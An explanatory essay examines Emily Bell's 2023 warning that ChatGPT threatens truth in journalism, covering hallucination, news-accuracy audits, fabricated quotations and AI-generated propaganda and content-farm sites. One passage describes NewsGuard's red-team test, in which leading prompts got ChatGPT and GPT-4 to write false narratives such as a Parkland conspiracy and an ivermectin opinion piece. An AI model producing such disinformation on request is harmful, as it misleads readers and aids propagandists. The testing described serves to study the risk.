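# Emily Bell's 2023 warning that ChatGPT could be disastrous for truth in journalism

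## What Emily Bell argued in March 2023, and who gave similar warnings

The Guardian published Emily Bell's column "A fake news frenzy: why ChatGPT could be disastrous for truth in journalism" on 3 March 2023. Bell, a British journalist, worked for the Guardian and its sister paper the Observer from 1990, and became editor-in-chief of the Guardian's website in 2001. Since 2010 she has directed the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University.

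OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose, in November 2022. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to Newsweek. Microsoft was testing a similar chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Bell was irritated that journalists who tried it wrote at length about its feelings and rudeness.

Understanding Bell's argument requires distinguishing misinformation from disinformation. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A chatbot can produce misinformation without anyone intending harm, and people who do intend harm can use it to produce disinformation.

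### How a language model writes

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. In training, the program receives a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the actual next word would have had a slightly higher probability. It does this billions of times. To write, it calculates the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far, picks one of the likelier ones partly at random, adds it to the text and starts again. The units are often fragments of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the words chosen at each step.

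That calculation does not measure whether a sentence is true. Models often produce true sentences because people often write them, so a model will nearly always complete "the capital of France is" correctly. But if a user asks for the result of an obscure drug trial, the training text may not contain the answer, while it contains thousands of sentences reporting other trials with a journal, a percentage and an assertive verb. The most likely continuation is then a plausible journal and percentage. This is called a hallucination, a false statement, quotation or source that a language model presents as fact without anyone intending it.

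In December 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that systems like ChatGPT model sequences of words rather than how the world works, so their accuracy is partly a matter of chance. The same process produces both true and false sentences, and a reader can't tell them apart by their style. The quality of the training text is another problem. According to Nieman Lab's *Generative AI brings wrongness at scale*, more than 80% of the weighted training data for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, came from the open web, including pages that Reddit users had linked to.

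### The argument in five premises

This section lists the steps of Bell's argument in order, with the evidence she gives for each. Her column does not number the steps.

1. **The systems write convincingly with no commitment to truth.** Bell says they excel at emulating human prose and cannot tell whether they are making sense. She borrows a phrase from MIT Technology Review, "notorious bullshitters", and quotes Charlie Beckett of the London School of Economics, who says that a newsroom with scruples about publishing lies would need a lot of human editing and factchecking to use ChatGPT.
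2. **They make such text cheap and available to many more people.** A single user, she suggests, could rapidly fill the internet with fake news stories that look like human work. She gives no figures for cost or output.
3. **People who deal in disinformation, fraud and fake local news do not need truth, so they gain most.** Here she points to online forums whose members praise ChatGPT as a way to make better fake reviews, comments and profiles, to a network of fake LinkedIn profiles, and to her own centre's research on "local" news sites with hidden political funding.
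4. **The chief harm is confusion and exhaustion from sheer volume.** A deepfake, meaning a realistic fabricated recording of a real person, is easy to debunk in Bell's view. She mentions one in which the actor Emma Watson appeared to read from *Mein Kampf*. The "real peril" for her is material in such quantity that it overwhelms the truth, or at least more balanced perspectives.
5. **Society is repeating its mistake with social media.** Investors and founders are again drowning out cautious voices. Her exhibits are a tweet by Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, dismissing the "AI Ethics crowd", and the 150% jump in BuzzFeed's share price after the company announced plans to use ChatGPT.

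Bell says ChatGPT has no commitment to truth. This is best understood as indifference, meaning that it produces statements without regard to whether they are true, whereas a liar has to know the truth in order to hide it. Such indifference is a serious defect in a reporter's tool, but not for someone who needs four hundred fake hotel reviews. Bell's argument relies on that difference to get from its first premise to its third.

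Bell's argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the least supported. A greater supply of falsehood harms readers only if it reaches and affects them, and Bell cites no study of readers. Her critics went on to attack this gap. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that producing falsehood had never been the hard part, and Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher whom Bell quotes approvingly on newsrooms, later co-wrote an article calling such fears overblown.

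The LinkedIn example is hard to check because Bell attributes it only to "a recent paper" with Stanford researchers. The paper may be *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which appeared that January with authors from Stanford, Georgetown and OpenAI.

### Fake local newspapers before ChatGPT

Her strongest evidence comes from the Tow Center's research on "pink slime" websites, which look like local newspapers but serve an undisclosed political or commercial interest. The centre's researcher Priyanjana Bengani found at least 450 of them in linked networks, with titles such as *East Michigan News* and *Hickory Sun*. She connected the sites through shared servers and web-analytics codes, and traced the networks to a conservative businessman, Brian Timpone. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’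 local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019) that 189 of the sites published more than 15,000 different stories over two weeks, and only about a hundred had a human reporter's byline. The others credited press releases or automated services, which drew on government statistics and petrol prices.

By late 2022 the network had about 1,200 sites and had received at least $1.6 million from three political action committees (PACs), which American donors use to fund campaigns, according to CJR's *‘Pink slime’ network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022). CJR's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024) gives a fuller count that includes nonprofit organisations and covers 2021 and 2022.

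This supports the third premise well. Political donors will pay for imitation local news, and producing it doesn't require great reporting. The deception lies in who is behind the filler, much of which isn't false. The evidence supports the second premise less, because Timpone's companies were producing thousands of automated stories before ChatGPT existed. A chatbot adds prose that doesn't read like a filled-in form, and it gives access to people who don't have a software company. Bell claims roughly this when she writes that ChatGPT makes the activity available to far more people.

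Bengani's 2019 study described the effect on readers as unclear. The centre later suggested that sites with small audiences might still do damage by flooding the zone, or publishing so much that accurate or balanced reporting is drowned out, whether or not anyone believes the individual items. In the account given in CJR's *‘Pink Slime’* (2024), low-quality stories dilute the local news supply, political opponents respond by setting up partisan outlets of their own, and residents who see rival "newspapers" fighting grow cynical about all local news, including honest reporting. The full report, Tow Center's *Pink Slime*, adds that the sites can also reach larger audiences, and documents examples of misinformation that began on them and then spread through conservative media and into candidates' campaign material. The centre presents the growth of cynicism only as a hypothesis, which it remains.

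### What Bell leaves out

The summary under the headline ends with a call to regulate the use of ChatGPT "now", but Bell makes no such proposal in the text. Near the end, she complains of an "unregulated track" without naming a law, a regulator or any duty she would place on OpenAI or publishers.

Bell does not claim that chatbots will destroy trust in journalism, though readers often take her column that way. Others warned about trust more directly. In January 2023, the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* reported experts' fears that ChatGPT would further reduce trust in information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Journalists and AI* raised the question of what place the software could have in journalism when public trust was already at a low. After ChatGPT attributed invented articles to the Guardian, Futurism warned that made-up sources could undermine real ones.

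Bell also flatly asserts that chatbots cannot have emotions, as a rebuke to credulous reporters. Her argument does not depend on this claim, since a chatbot with emotions could be just as careless about facts.

### The other warnings

Joan Donovan, then research director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center and a specialist in media manipulation, came closest to Bell's first premise. According to CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023), she told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI programs have no way to tell true information from false. Bell writes about how the software handles words, but Donovan also worried about the material that had gone into it. Her team had tried an early version of ChatGPT and found that it drew on 4chan, a forum full of conspiracy theories.

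Jessica Cecil shared the first premise, but where Bell feared too many texts, Cecil feared a single text replacing many, which could happen without propagandists or a large volume of text. She had run the Trusted News Initiative, an alliance of broadcasters, newspapers and technology platforms that alerted one another to dangerous falsehoods. *ChatGPT has opened a new front in the fake news wars* (Cecil, 2023) points out that search engines used to return a list of links for the reader to choose from. A chatbot returns one finished answer, with its sources in footnotes at best, so the reader cannot know whether the BBC or a Russian bot is behind it. Cecil cited a small test by Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University, who found factual errors in ChatGPT's answers to 7 of 15 questions about the news. Fifteen questions are too few to establish an error rate, but enough to show that the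 problem was not rare.

Marcus made more of Bell's points than anyone else, and did so three months earlier. He also gave cost figures, which Bell did not. Russian "troll farms", offices that pay people to post propaganda, spent over a million dollars a month around the 2016 election, while a custom language model could be had for under $500,000. The comparison somewhat overstates his case, since it sets the running budget of a whole operation against the one-off price of its writing tool. He matched Bell's fourth premise almost exactly when he wrote that for propagandists the unreliability of these models is "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He tied this to the "firehose of falsehood", a name from a 2016 RAND Corporation report for a Russian method that relies on volume and uncertainty and does not require consistency.

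Marcus's example of a flood already under way was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. It had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were wrong. Marcus acknowledged that the people posting them were mostly not malicious, but the volume of misinformation had become a problem even without an intent to deceive.

Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, tested how easy it had become to create a fake newspaper. His article for Poynter (2023) describes the *Suncoast Sentinel*, an invented paper for St. Petersburg, Florida. In under half an hour, ChatGPT gave him a masthead and staff biographies. It then produced a corrections policy, code for a home page and a story accusing local officials of rigging an election. Another program made the staff portraits in about two minutes. The copy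 was dull and got the mayor's name wrong twice, but the experiment directly supports the second premise and the part of the third about fake local news.

Mahadevan also explains why low costs matter to readers, which Bell leaves implicit. Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, told him that a tidy layout with bylines and headshots used to be expensive, and so was at least weak evidence that an outlet was real. These features stop being evidence once anyone can have them for free. Bengani, from Bell's own centre, was more cautious in the same piece. She agreed that the barriers were falling but did not expect ChatGPT to be "transformative overnight", and recalled that earlier alarms over deepfakes and AI images had not been followed by any influential disinformation campaign.

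*The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023) reported a test of ChatGPT by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Its analysts asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives from the company's catalogue of 1,131. ChatGPT produced the falsehood in 80 cases, which became the most quoted number of those months. One prompt asked for an account of the Parkland school shooting in the style of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Another asked for an opinion piece, written as an opponent of vaccines, on ivermectin as a proven treatment for Covid-19. The resulting piece cited an 83% fall in hospital admissions that matched no study NewsGuard could find.

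NewsGuard's prompts were leading, some took as many as five attempts, and the analysts state that they were imitating bad actors, not ordinary users. The test therefore supports Bell's third premise, that someone who wants propaganda can get it. It does not measure how often ChatGPT misled people who asked a straight question, or whether anybody would read or believe the results. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest, and within weeks was citing the test to promote a product for AI companies.

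In one of NewsGuard's 20 failed attempts, an analyst asked for an article in Donald Trump's voice claiming that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and ChatGPT declined and called the theory baseless. Donovan's "any way" and Marcus's similar claim that these systems contain no mechanism for checking truth are therefore a little too strong. The training text also includes debunkings, and OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests. But when NewsGuard repeated the exercise with GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023, it got the false narrative 100 times out of 100, as News Literacy Matters reports.

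These writers disagreed with Bell, and with each other, about remedies. Marcus wanted platforms to remove misleading machine-made content, stricter checks on who holds an account, and new AI that combines language models with databases and formal reasoning. He also suggested a law that would treat malicious misinformation somewhat like libel once a publisher passed a set volume, such as a certain number of items a month. Cecil thought regulation too slow, and noted that Russia uses the label of disinformation to suppress free speech; she proposed a wider alliance of news providers and platforms. Mahadevan trusted readers to leave a suspicious site and look up what others say about it. Bengani advised pasting a passage into Google to check for plagiarism, which catches a site that copies press releases but would miss one whose text a model had written from scratch.

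## Text written without regard for truth, in chatbots and in newsrooms

In autumn 2025 a website called Berawang News published an article about Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated encyclopedia. It quoted "Dr. Emily Bell" as saying that AI in information sharing "could be transformative" but "also raises questions about accountability and ethics". Bell never said this and has no doctorate, as CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) reports, though the quotation is so bland that she might well agree with it. A false quotation like this can come about in several ways.

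If someone at Berawang News knew that Bell had not said the words and wanted readers to believe she had, the quotation was a lie. If a reporter heard the words on a podcast and mixed up two speakers, it was an honest error, which the reporter would want to correct. Or the site's owner may have asked a language model for an article, and the model added a quotation because articles about technology often include a professor's opinion. In that case the quotation was a hallucination, and nobody chose to invent it. If the owner then published the article without caring whether Bell had said the words, the owner was indifferent to truth.

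A hallucination is always false, but someone indifferent to truth can also say true things. If Bell had happened to say those exact words that week, the quotation would have been accurate, but the site would have been just as careless. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* is a well-known account of such carelessness.

Bell's first premise is that chatbots have no commitment to truth. Looking at what a chatbot does when it doesn't have the answer tests this better than counting its false answers. A count can't distinguish being wrong from not caring, because even careful reporters make mistakes and careless ones are often right.

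### CNET, BuzzFeed and the Guardian

CNET, a technology news site, began publishing personal-finance articles drafted by an AI tool in November 2022. One said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when the correct figure is $300. After outside reporters pointed out mistakes, CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them. Futurism also mentions plagiarised passages. The errors got through even though CNET had told readers that an editor had factchecked each article.

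BuzzFeed's shares rose 150% on its plan to use OpenAI's technology for personalised quizzes. The quizzes appeared in February 2023, followed by travel guides credited to "Buzzy the Robot". By April, when the company closed its prize-winning newsroom, BuzzFeed News, the shares had lost the whole gain. The AI plan did not cause the closure. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive, said he had been slow to accept that the big platforms would not provide the audience or money to support free journalism made for social media.

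A researcher asked the Guardian about an article that nobody could find in its archive. The reporter named as the author thought the headline sounded like something they might have written, but ChatGPT had made the article up. Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, worried that real names make invented stories more believable. He also feared that people who couldn't find such an article might conclude that the Guardian had secretly removed it.

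Futurism describes a similar case with a better outcome. A journalist at Insider received a ChatGPT response that named the AI researcher Kate Crawford as a leading critic of the podcaster Lex Fridman and included links as evidence. The journalist discovered the fabrication by contacting Crawford, who said the links were fake.

### How chatbots answer questions about the news

In March 2025 Bell's Tow Center published a test of eight AI search tools, which search the live web before answering. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search would return the original article in the first three results.

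CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Two paid versions gave more correct answers than their free equivalents, but also more incorrect ones, because they declined less often. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

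The test is better evidence of chatbots' disregard for truth than of how often they mislead ordinary users. Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' access to their sites, but a tool can report that it couldn't reach an article, and most of these tools named the wrong one instead.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with more typical questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

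EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers it examined from four AI assistants. That widely quoted figure includes missing context and poor sourcing as well as falsehoods. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers. Accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the four assistants hardly differed in this respect. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

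Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and attributed to the city council a statement that the BBC could not find anywhere. If each answer independently carries a 12% risk, a journalist who takes quotations from ten such answers has about a 72% chance of taking seriously faulty quotations from at least one of them.

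The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's finding that the share of news questions chatbots did not answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. By then, companies had given their chatbots web search.

The broadcasters have an interest in these results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, but they did report improvement. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the earlier round had used paid versions of some assistants. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures that July.

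Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six newer chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Four of the six scored above 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. Scores dropped by 16 to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer without options. More than 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source, and chatbots that found it usually answered correctly.

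When the researchers slipped a false detail into the question, chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled accepted the false detail 64% of the time. "Why did Bell call Grokipedia transformative?" would be a question of this kind, and a reporter who wanted to keep to the truth would first check whether she had.

In tests from 2026, chatbots' accuracy varied with the questions. The British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found many reliable answers, but also some outdated figures and missing caveats (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. In a test described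 in Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods and passed them on less often than search engines did.

### Guessing when a model does not know

The firm Artificial Analysis measures what models do when they lack an answer. Its AA-Omniscience test asks hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, which models must answer from memory, without searching the web. In autumn 2026, one of the results, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model covered in the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%.

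Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the 59% rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, rather than among all responses. If a model fails to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it answered about 24 of those 40 wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 16.

The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, the two figures give a rough breakdown of each model's answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which works out at about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, or about 59 right and 5 wrong. Gemini answered fewer questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it declined to answer much more often.

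Some of this difference comes from how companies train and grade their models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better than leaving a blank. If the test instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely than not to be right. Most tests have used the first system, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, partly blames them for training models to give confident guesses instead of admitting uncertainty.

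The paper also traces errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To write a valid answer, a model must in effect tell valid answers from invalid ones, and sometimes it will fail. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They also point out that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors.

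Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test in late 2025, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the older figure isn't strictly comparable, but the fall to 4% or 11% for Google's models is too large to dismiss.

Bell's first premise is therefore too broad, because it doesn't hold for all such systems. If a model guesses on only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, something in it must track, at least roughly, whether it knows the answer, and its training must have taught it to act on that. This falls short of a good reporter's concern for the truth, since the model doesn't check anything and can still be confidently mistaken. But it would have been much less likely than the chatbots of 2023 to make up a quotation from Bell. If a model guesses on 59% of those questions, her description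 still fits much of what it does at the limits of its knowledge. Artificial Analysis also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second of all models for the share of questions it gets right, so a newsroom that chooses a model only for its knowledge may get one that often guesses.

### The false quotations reach Bell

The Tow Center discovered the fictitious "Dr. Emily Bell" after its staff set up a program in October 2025 that used a language model to sort online alerts and notify them when news articles mentioned their research. Within days it was alerting them to sites they had never heard of. Berawang News had credited its article to John M. Anderson, a real journalist who had nothing to do with it. Other sites, including a former military journal, attributed further opinions about Grokipedia to "Dr. Bell". The centre had no reason to think any of these sites had many readers.

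Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former head of the publisher Mediahuis's Irish division, was a Mediahuis fellow whose work included exploring the responsible use of AI. In early 2026, the Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos noticed that Vandermeersch had written about a Tow Center project and quoted eight people, including Bell, as saying things they had not said in it. Van den Bos then found fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. Bell recounts the case in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

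Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and trusted the summaries. He said he had wrongly presented text as quotations when it should have been paraphrased. Bell replied that nobody can paraphrase words that don't exist. She had searched for the remark about "immersive knowledge" that he had attributed to her and found no trace of it.

He says the AI tools hallucinated and he made an honest mistake in believing them. That may explain why he got people's views wrong, but it doesn't explain the quotation marks, which readers take to mean a person's exact words. He was himself indifferent to truth, because he used quotation marks without checking the words, and an editor of his experience knew what the marks meant.

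Bell puts much of the blame on publishers, who she thinks are too quick to believe technology companies that offer to "help" journalism. She says nearly every example she can think of did the opposite. Two months earlier, in CJR's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026), she had warned that OpenAI, Perplexity and Palantir were embedding themselves in newsrooms to serve their own objectives, though she acknowledged that Google had given hundreds of millions of dollars to journalism projects.

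Technology companies' past dealings with publishers give Bell's warning some support. Google and Facebook each promised $1 billion for news in 2020 and 2021, but within a few years Google had scaled back its work with publishers and Facebook had largely withdrawn. CJR's *Journalism Zero* (2025), a Tow Center report based on 34 interviews, quotes a news executive who says the industry doesn't learn well from its mistakes. Other executives thought it wiser to work with AI companies and understand the technology than to ignore it.

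Bell's explanation may account for why publishers are so eager to adopt AI tools, but it doesn't explain why Vandermeersch, who had spent his career in newspapers, failed to open the reports he was quoting. Bell offers no evidence that a technology company's offer led him to work that way.

### Whether human checking works

AI models can be useful in newsrooms even if they are unreliable. Newsrooms use them to search large sets of documents, translate, suggest headlines and turn articles into other formats. A journalist who has the original can check the result and may still save time. The Tow Center's alert program worked this way, since a researcher lost only a minute if it flagged the wrong page. After it flagged Berawang News, people read the article and emailed the real John Anderson.

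Summaries are different, because they save time by sparing the journalist the reading, and checking one against the whole report loses most of that benefit. According to Bell, the Irish Times columnist Fintan O'Toole concluded from the Vandermeersch case that there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this type of journalism. He is close to right about quotations taken from summaries. The only safe method is to find each quotation in the original, though software can make that search quick.

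Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, were more optimistic. They wrote that publishers' controls would "plausibly" limit accidental AI errors in the news, and cited research on the AI policies news organisations were drawing up. They added that some publishers might fail to introduce controls or not understand the problem.

The CNET and Vandermeersch cases fit that caveat better than they fit the forecast. CNET had editors checking its articles, and Mediahuis employed Vandermeersch partly to think about responsible use. In both cases, outsiders prompted the correction after publication. Tobitt (2026) documents other failures in *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, with examples from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times.

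However, a list of failures can't show how often controls succeed, because errors that editors catch before publication rarely become news. Nobody has measured what share of AI-assisted articles contain an invented fact, so the forecast could still be right for most large publishers, though it is more doubtful for small ones. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated. These articles were disproportionately common in smaller local outlets, and the papers rarely told their readers.

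## Cheap falsehood in the hands of propagandists and profiteers

A few days after Bell's column appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that people were overestimating the danger of machine-written propaganda. Meta had just announced LLaMA, a language model meant for researchers, and somebody leaked it within about a week. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run a capable model without a company monitoring its use, and many experts expected a wave of scams and disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor, who did not mention Bell, replied that lies were already very cheap to produce. The harder part of an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift opinion, is finding people who will fall for it, and cheaper text does little to help with that. They worried more about chatbots that could tailor an argument to one person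 in conversation.

They also noted that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. They knew of many cases of people using models to save time or make money, as with students' essays and CNET's finance articles, but classed these as non-malicious because nobody meant to harm the reader.

Narayanan and Kapoor then proposed that, with LLaMA now out, people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. Their colleague Matt Salganik asked whether malicious users might just be harder to catch. They replied that this was possible but unlikely, because software that detects machine-written text works fairly well on large batches, even though it often misjudges single items.

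The absence ended in September 2023, when a Russian-run site posing as an American news outlet began rewriting articles with AI. The BBC exposed it that December. Two months later, Fortune (2024) reported that the campaign of Philadelphia's sheriff, Rochelle Bilal, had removed more than 30 flattering "news" stories that a consultant had generated with ChatGPT. According to OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, the Russian network CopyCop filled over 300 sites using Meta's Llama 3 models, successors to the leaked model, which it ran on its own machines.

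That settles whether propagandists would use the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor have done better on the separate question of whether the tools helped propagandists reach anybody.

### Counting AI content farms

The best-known evidence that supply has grown is NewsGuard's count of AI content farms, sites that look like ordinary news outlets but publish largely machine-written articles without saying so. The company found 49 of them, in seven languages, in May 2023, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Some published hundreds of articles a day. The count more than doubled in two weeks, according to MediaPost, and had reached 3,006 by March 2026 (NewsGuard, 2026).

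A site qualifies for the current list if a substantial portion of its content comes from AI, it doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader is likely to assume that people wrote it. Falsehood is not a criterion, so the list can include a site that uses AI to paraphrase other people's football reports accurately, and it excludes sites whose false stories were written by people.

The list also leaves out sites that are open about using AI. Howard (2026), in *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting*, describes Prism News, which uses AI to rewrite local journalism in northern Michigan. If such a site clearly labels its articles as machine-written, it falls outside NewsGuard's definition, but it may still take readers from the newspaper whose work it rewrites.

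The rise from 49 to 3,006 is roughly sixtyfold, but it reflects both growth in the number of sites and improvement in NewsGuard's ability to find them. Some of the early sites were easy to identify. One ran a headline containing an AI-generated apology for being unable to fulfil the prompt. For the 2026 count, software from a company called Pangram Labs flags suspicious sites for NewsGuard's analysts to review. It finds sites without such obvious errors, including some that may have existed for years.

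NewsGuard says its list more than doubled in a year, which works out at more than 125 additions a month, yet it puts the current rate at 300 to 500 new sites a month. The sites are probably multiplying much faster than before, and the new detector is probably also working through a backlog. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in a frightening number, since the figures come from the launch announcement for a data feed that advertisers and platforms can license.

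Yet 3,006 is almost certainly too low as a worldwide total. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who writes for the news site Next, has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). He began in early 2024, when Google's alerts kept sending him to unfamiliar outlets whose journalists turned out not to exist. Press Gazette reported an earlier count of his at a little over 4,000. He kept the list of those sites secret, so others cannot easily check his numbers, and his total rises partly because he keeps looking.

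Even so, the two counts together leave little doubt that supply has grown a great deal, consistent with Bell's second premise. The French figures give less support to the other part of that premise, that many more people would gain access to the tools. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites. If "most" means at least half, they average 25 or more sites each, so a small group of operators accounts for much of the growth.

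None of these numbers measures readership. One operator can set up fifty sites in an afternoon without attracting a single visitor. The ratings company Médiamétrie, with Next and GESTE, an association of online publishers, has done some measurement of the French sites' audiences. GESTE (2026) reports strong growth, but also that visitors spend less time on each page than they do on traditional media and open a third as many pages. This suggests that visitors arrive by accident and leave. Even so, Jordaan reports that false stories on such sites reach millions.

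### Advertising, fraud and propaganda

Bell grouped propagandists, fraudsters and the owners of fake local papers together, but their motives differ, and so does their need for readers.

Most of the French operators are specialists in search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank highly on Google. They have no evident interest in what anyone believes. They make money either by selling links that push other companies' sites up the rankings, which requires hardly any readers, or by getting their articles into Google Discover, the feed of suggested stories on people's phones, and collecting advertising income from the visits. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) links to a Next article whose headline translates as "our job is to con Google to make money".

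Fraudsters use the same methods. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a single group whose members left their prompts visible in the sites' code. Such operations usually trick visitors into handing over payment details or advertisers into paying for worthless space.

Propagandists appear to run a minority of the sites. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites on its list, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The list also includes other states' sites, but NewsGuard gives no total for them. A sponsor can keep a propaganda site going for years without an audience, whereas a site funded by advertising has to attract visits or close. Cutting off advertising, which is the purpose of NewsGuard's product, would therefore hurt the profiteers but have little effect on the Russian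 operation.

In practice the two groups supply each other with material, and a made-up story can serve as propaganda whatever its author's motive. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship because the rapper Bad Bunny was chosen for the halftime show. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands. Another content farm, CitizenWatchReport, claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media picked up that story, and large American social media accounts then spread it.

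So Bell was right that people who don't care about the truth would adopt these tools eagerly. Her stronger claim, that they would gain the most, is untested. The counts cover only deceptive sites, and nobody has compared those sites' gains with those of honest publishers, translators or researchers who use the same models.

### What a Russian site gained from AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is a rare study of a propaganda outlet before and after it adopted AI. The outlet, DC Weekly, was a Russian-run site that the BBC exposed in December 2023 with help from researchers at Clemson University. Its journalists were fictitious, and it used a professional template bought off the shelf. Among its ordinary news it planted more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The most successful one falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought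 luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

The researchers downloaded nearly every post the site had published before its exposure and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September every story was a word-for-word copy from another outlet, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state channel RT, with the source's name replaced by DC Weekly's. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched an article published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first new articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. Other leftover text, such as a note that the article took a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government, revealed the operators' instructions.

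Daily output rose to 2.4 times its previous level. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the AI period with the busier months before that to avoid overstating the increase. The model also helped choose the material by scoring articles for importance and explaining the scores.

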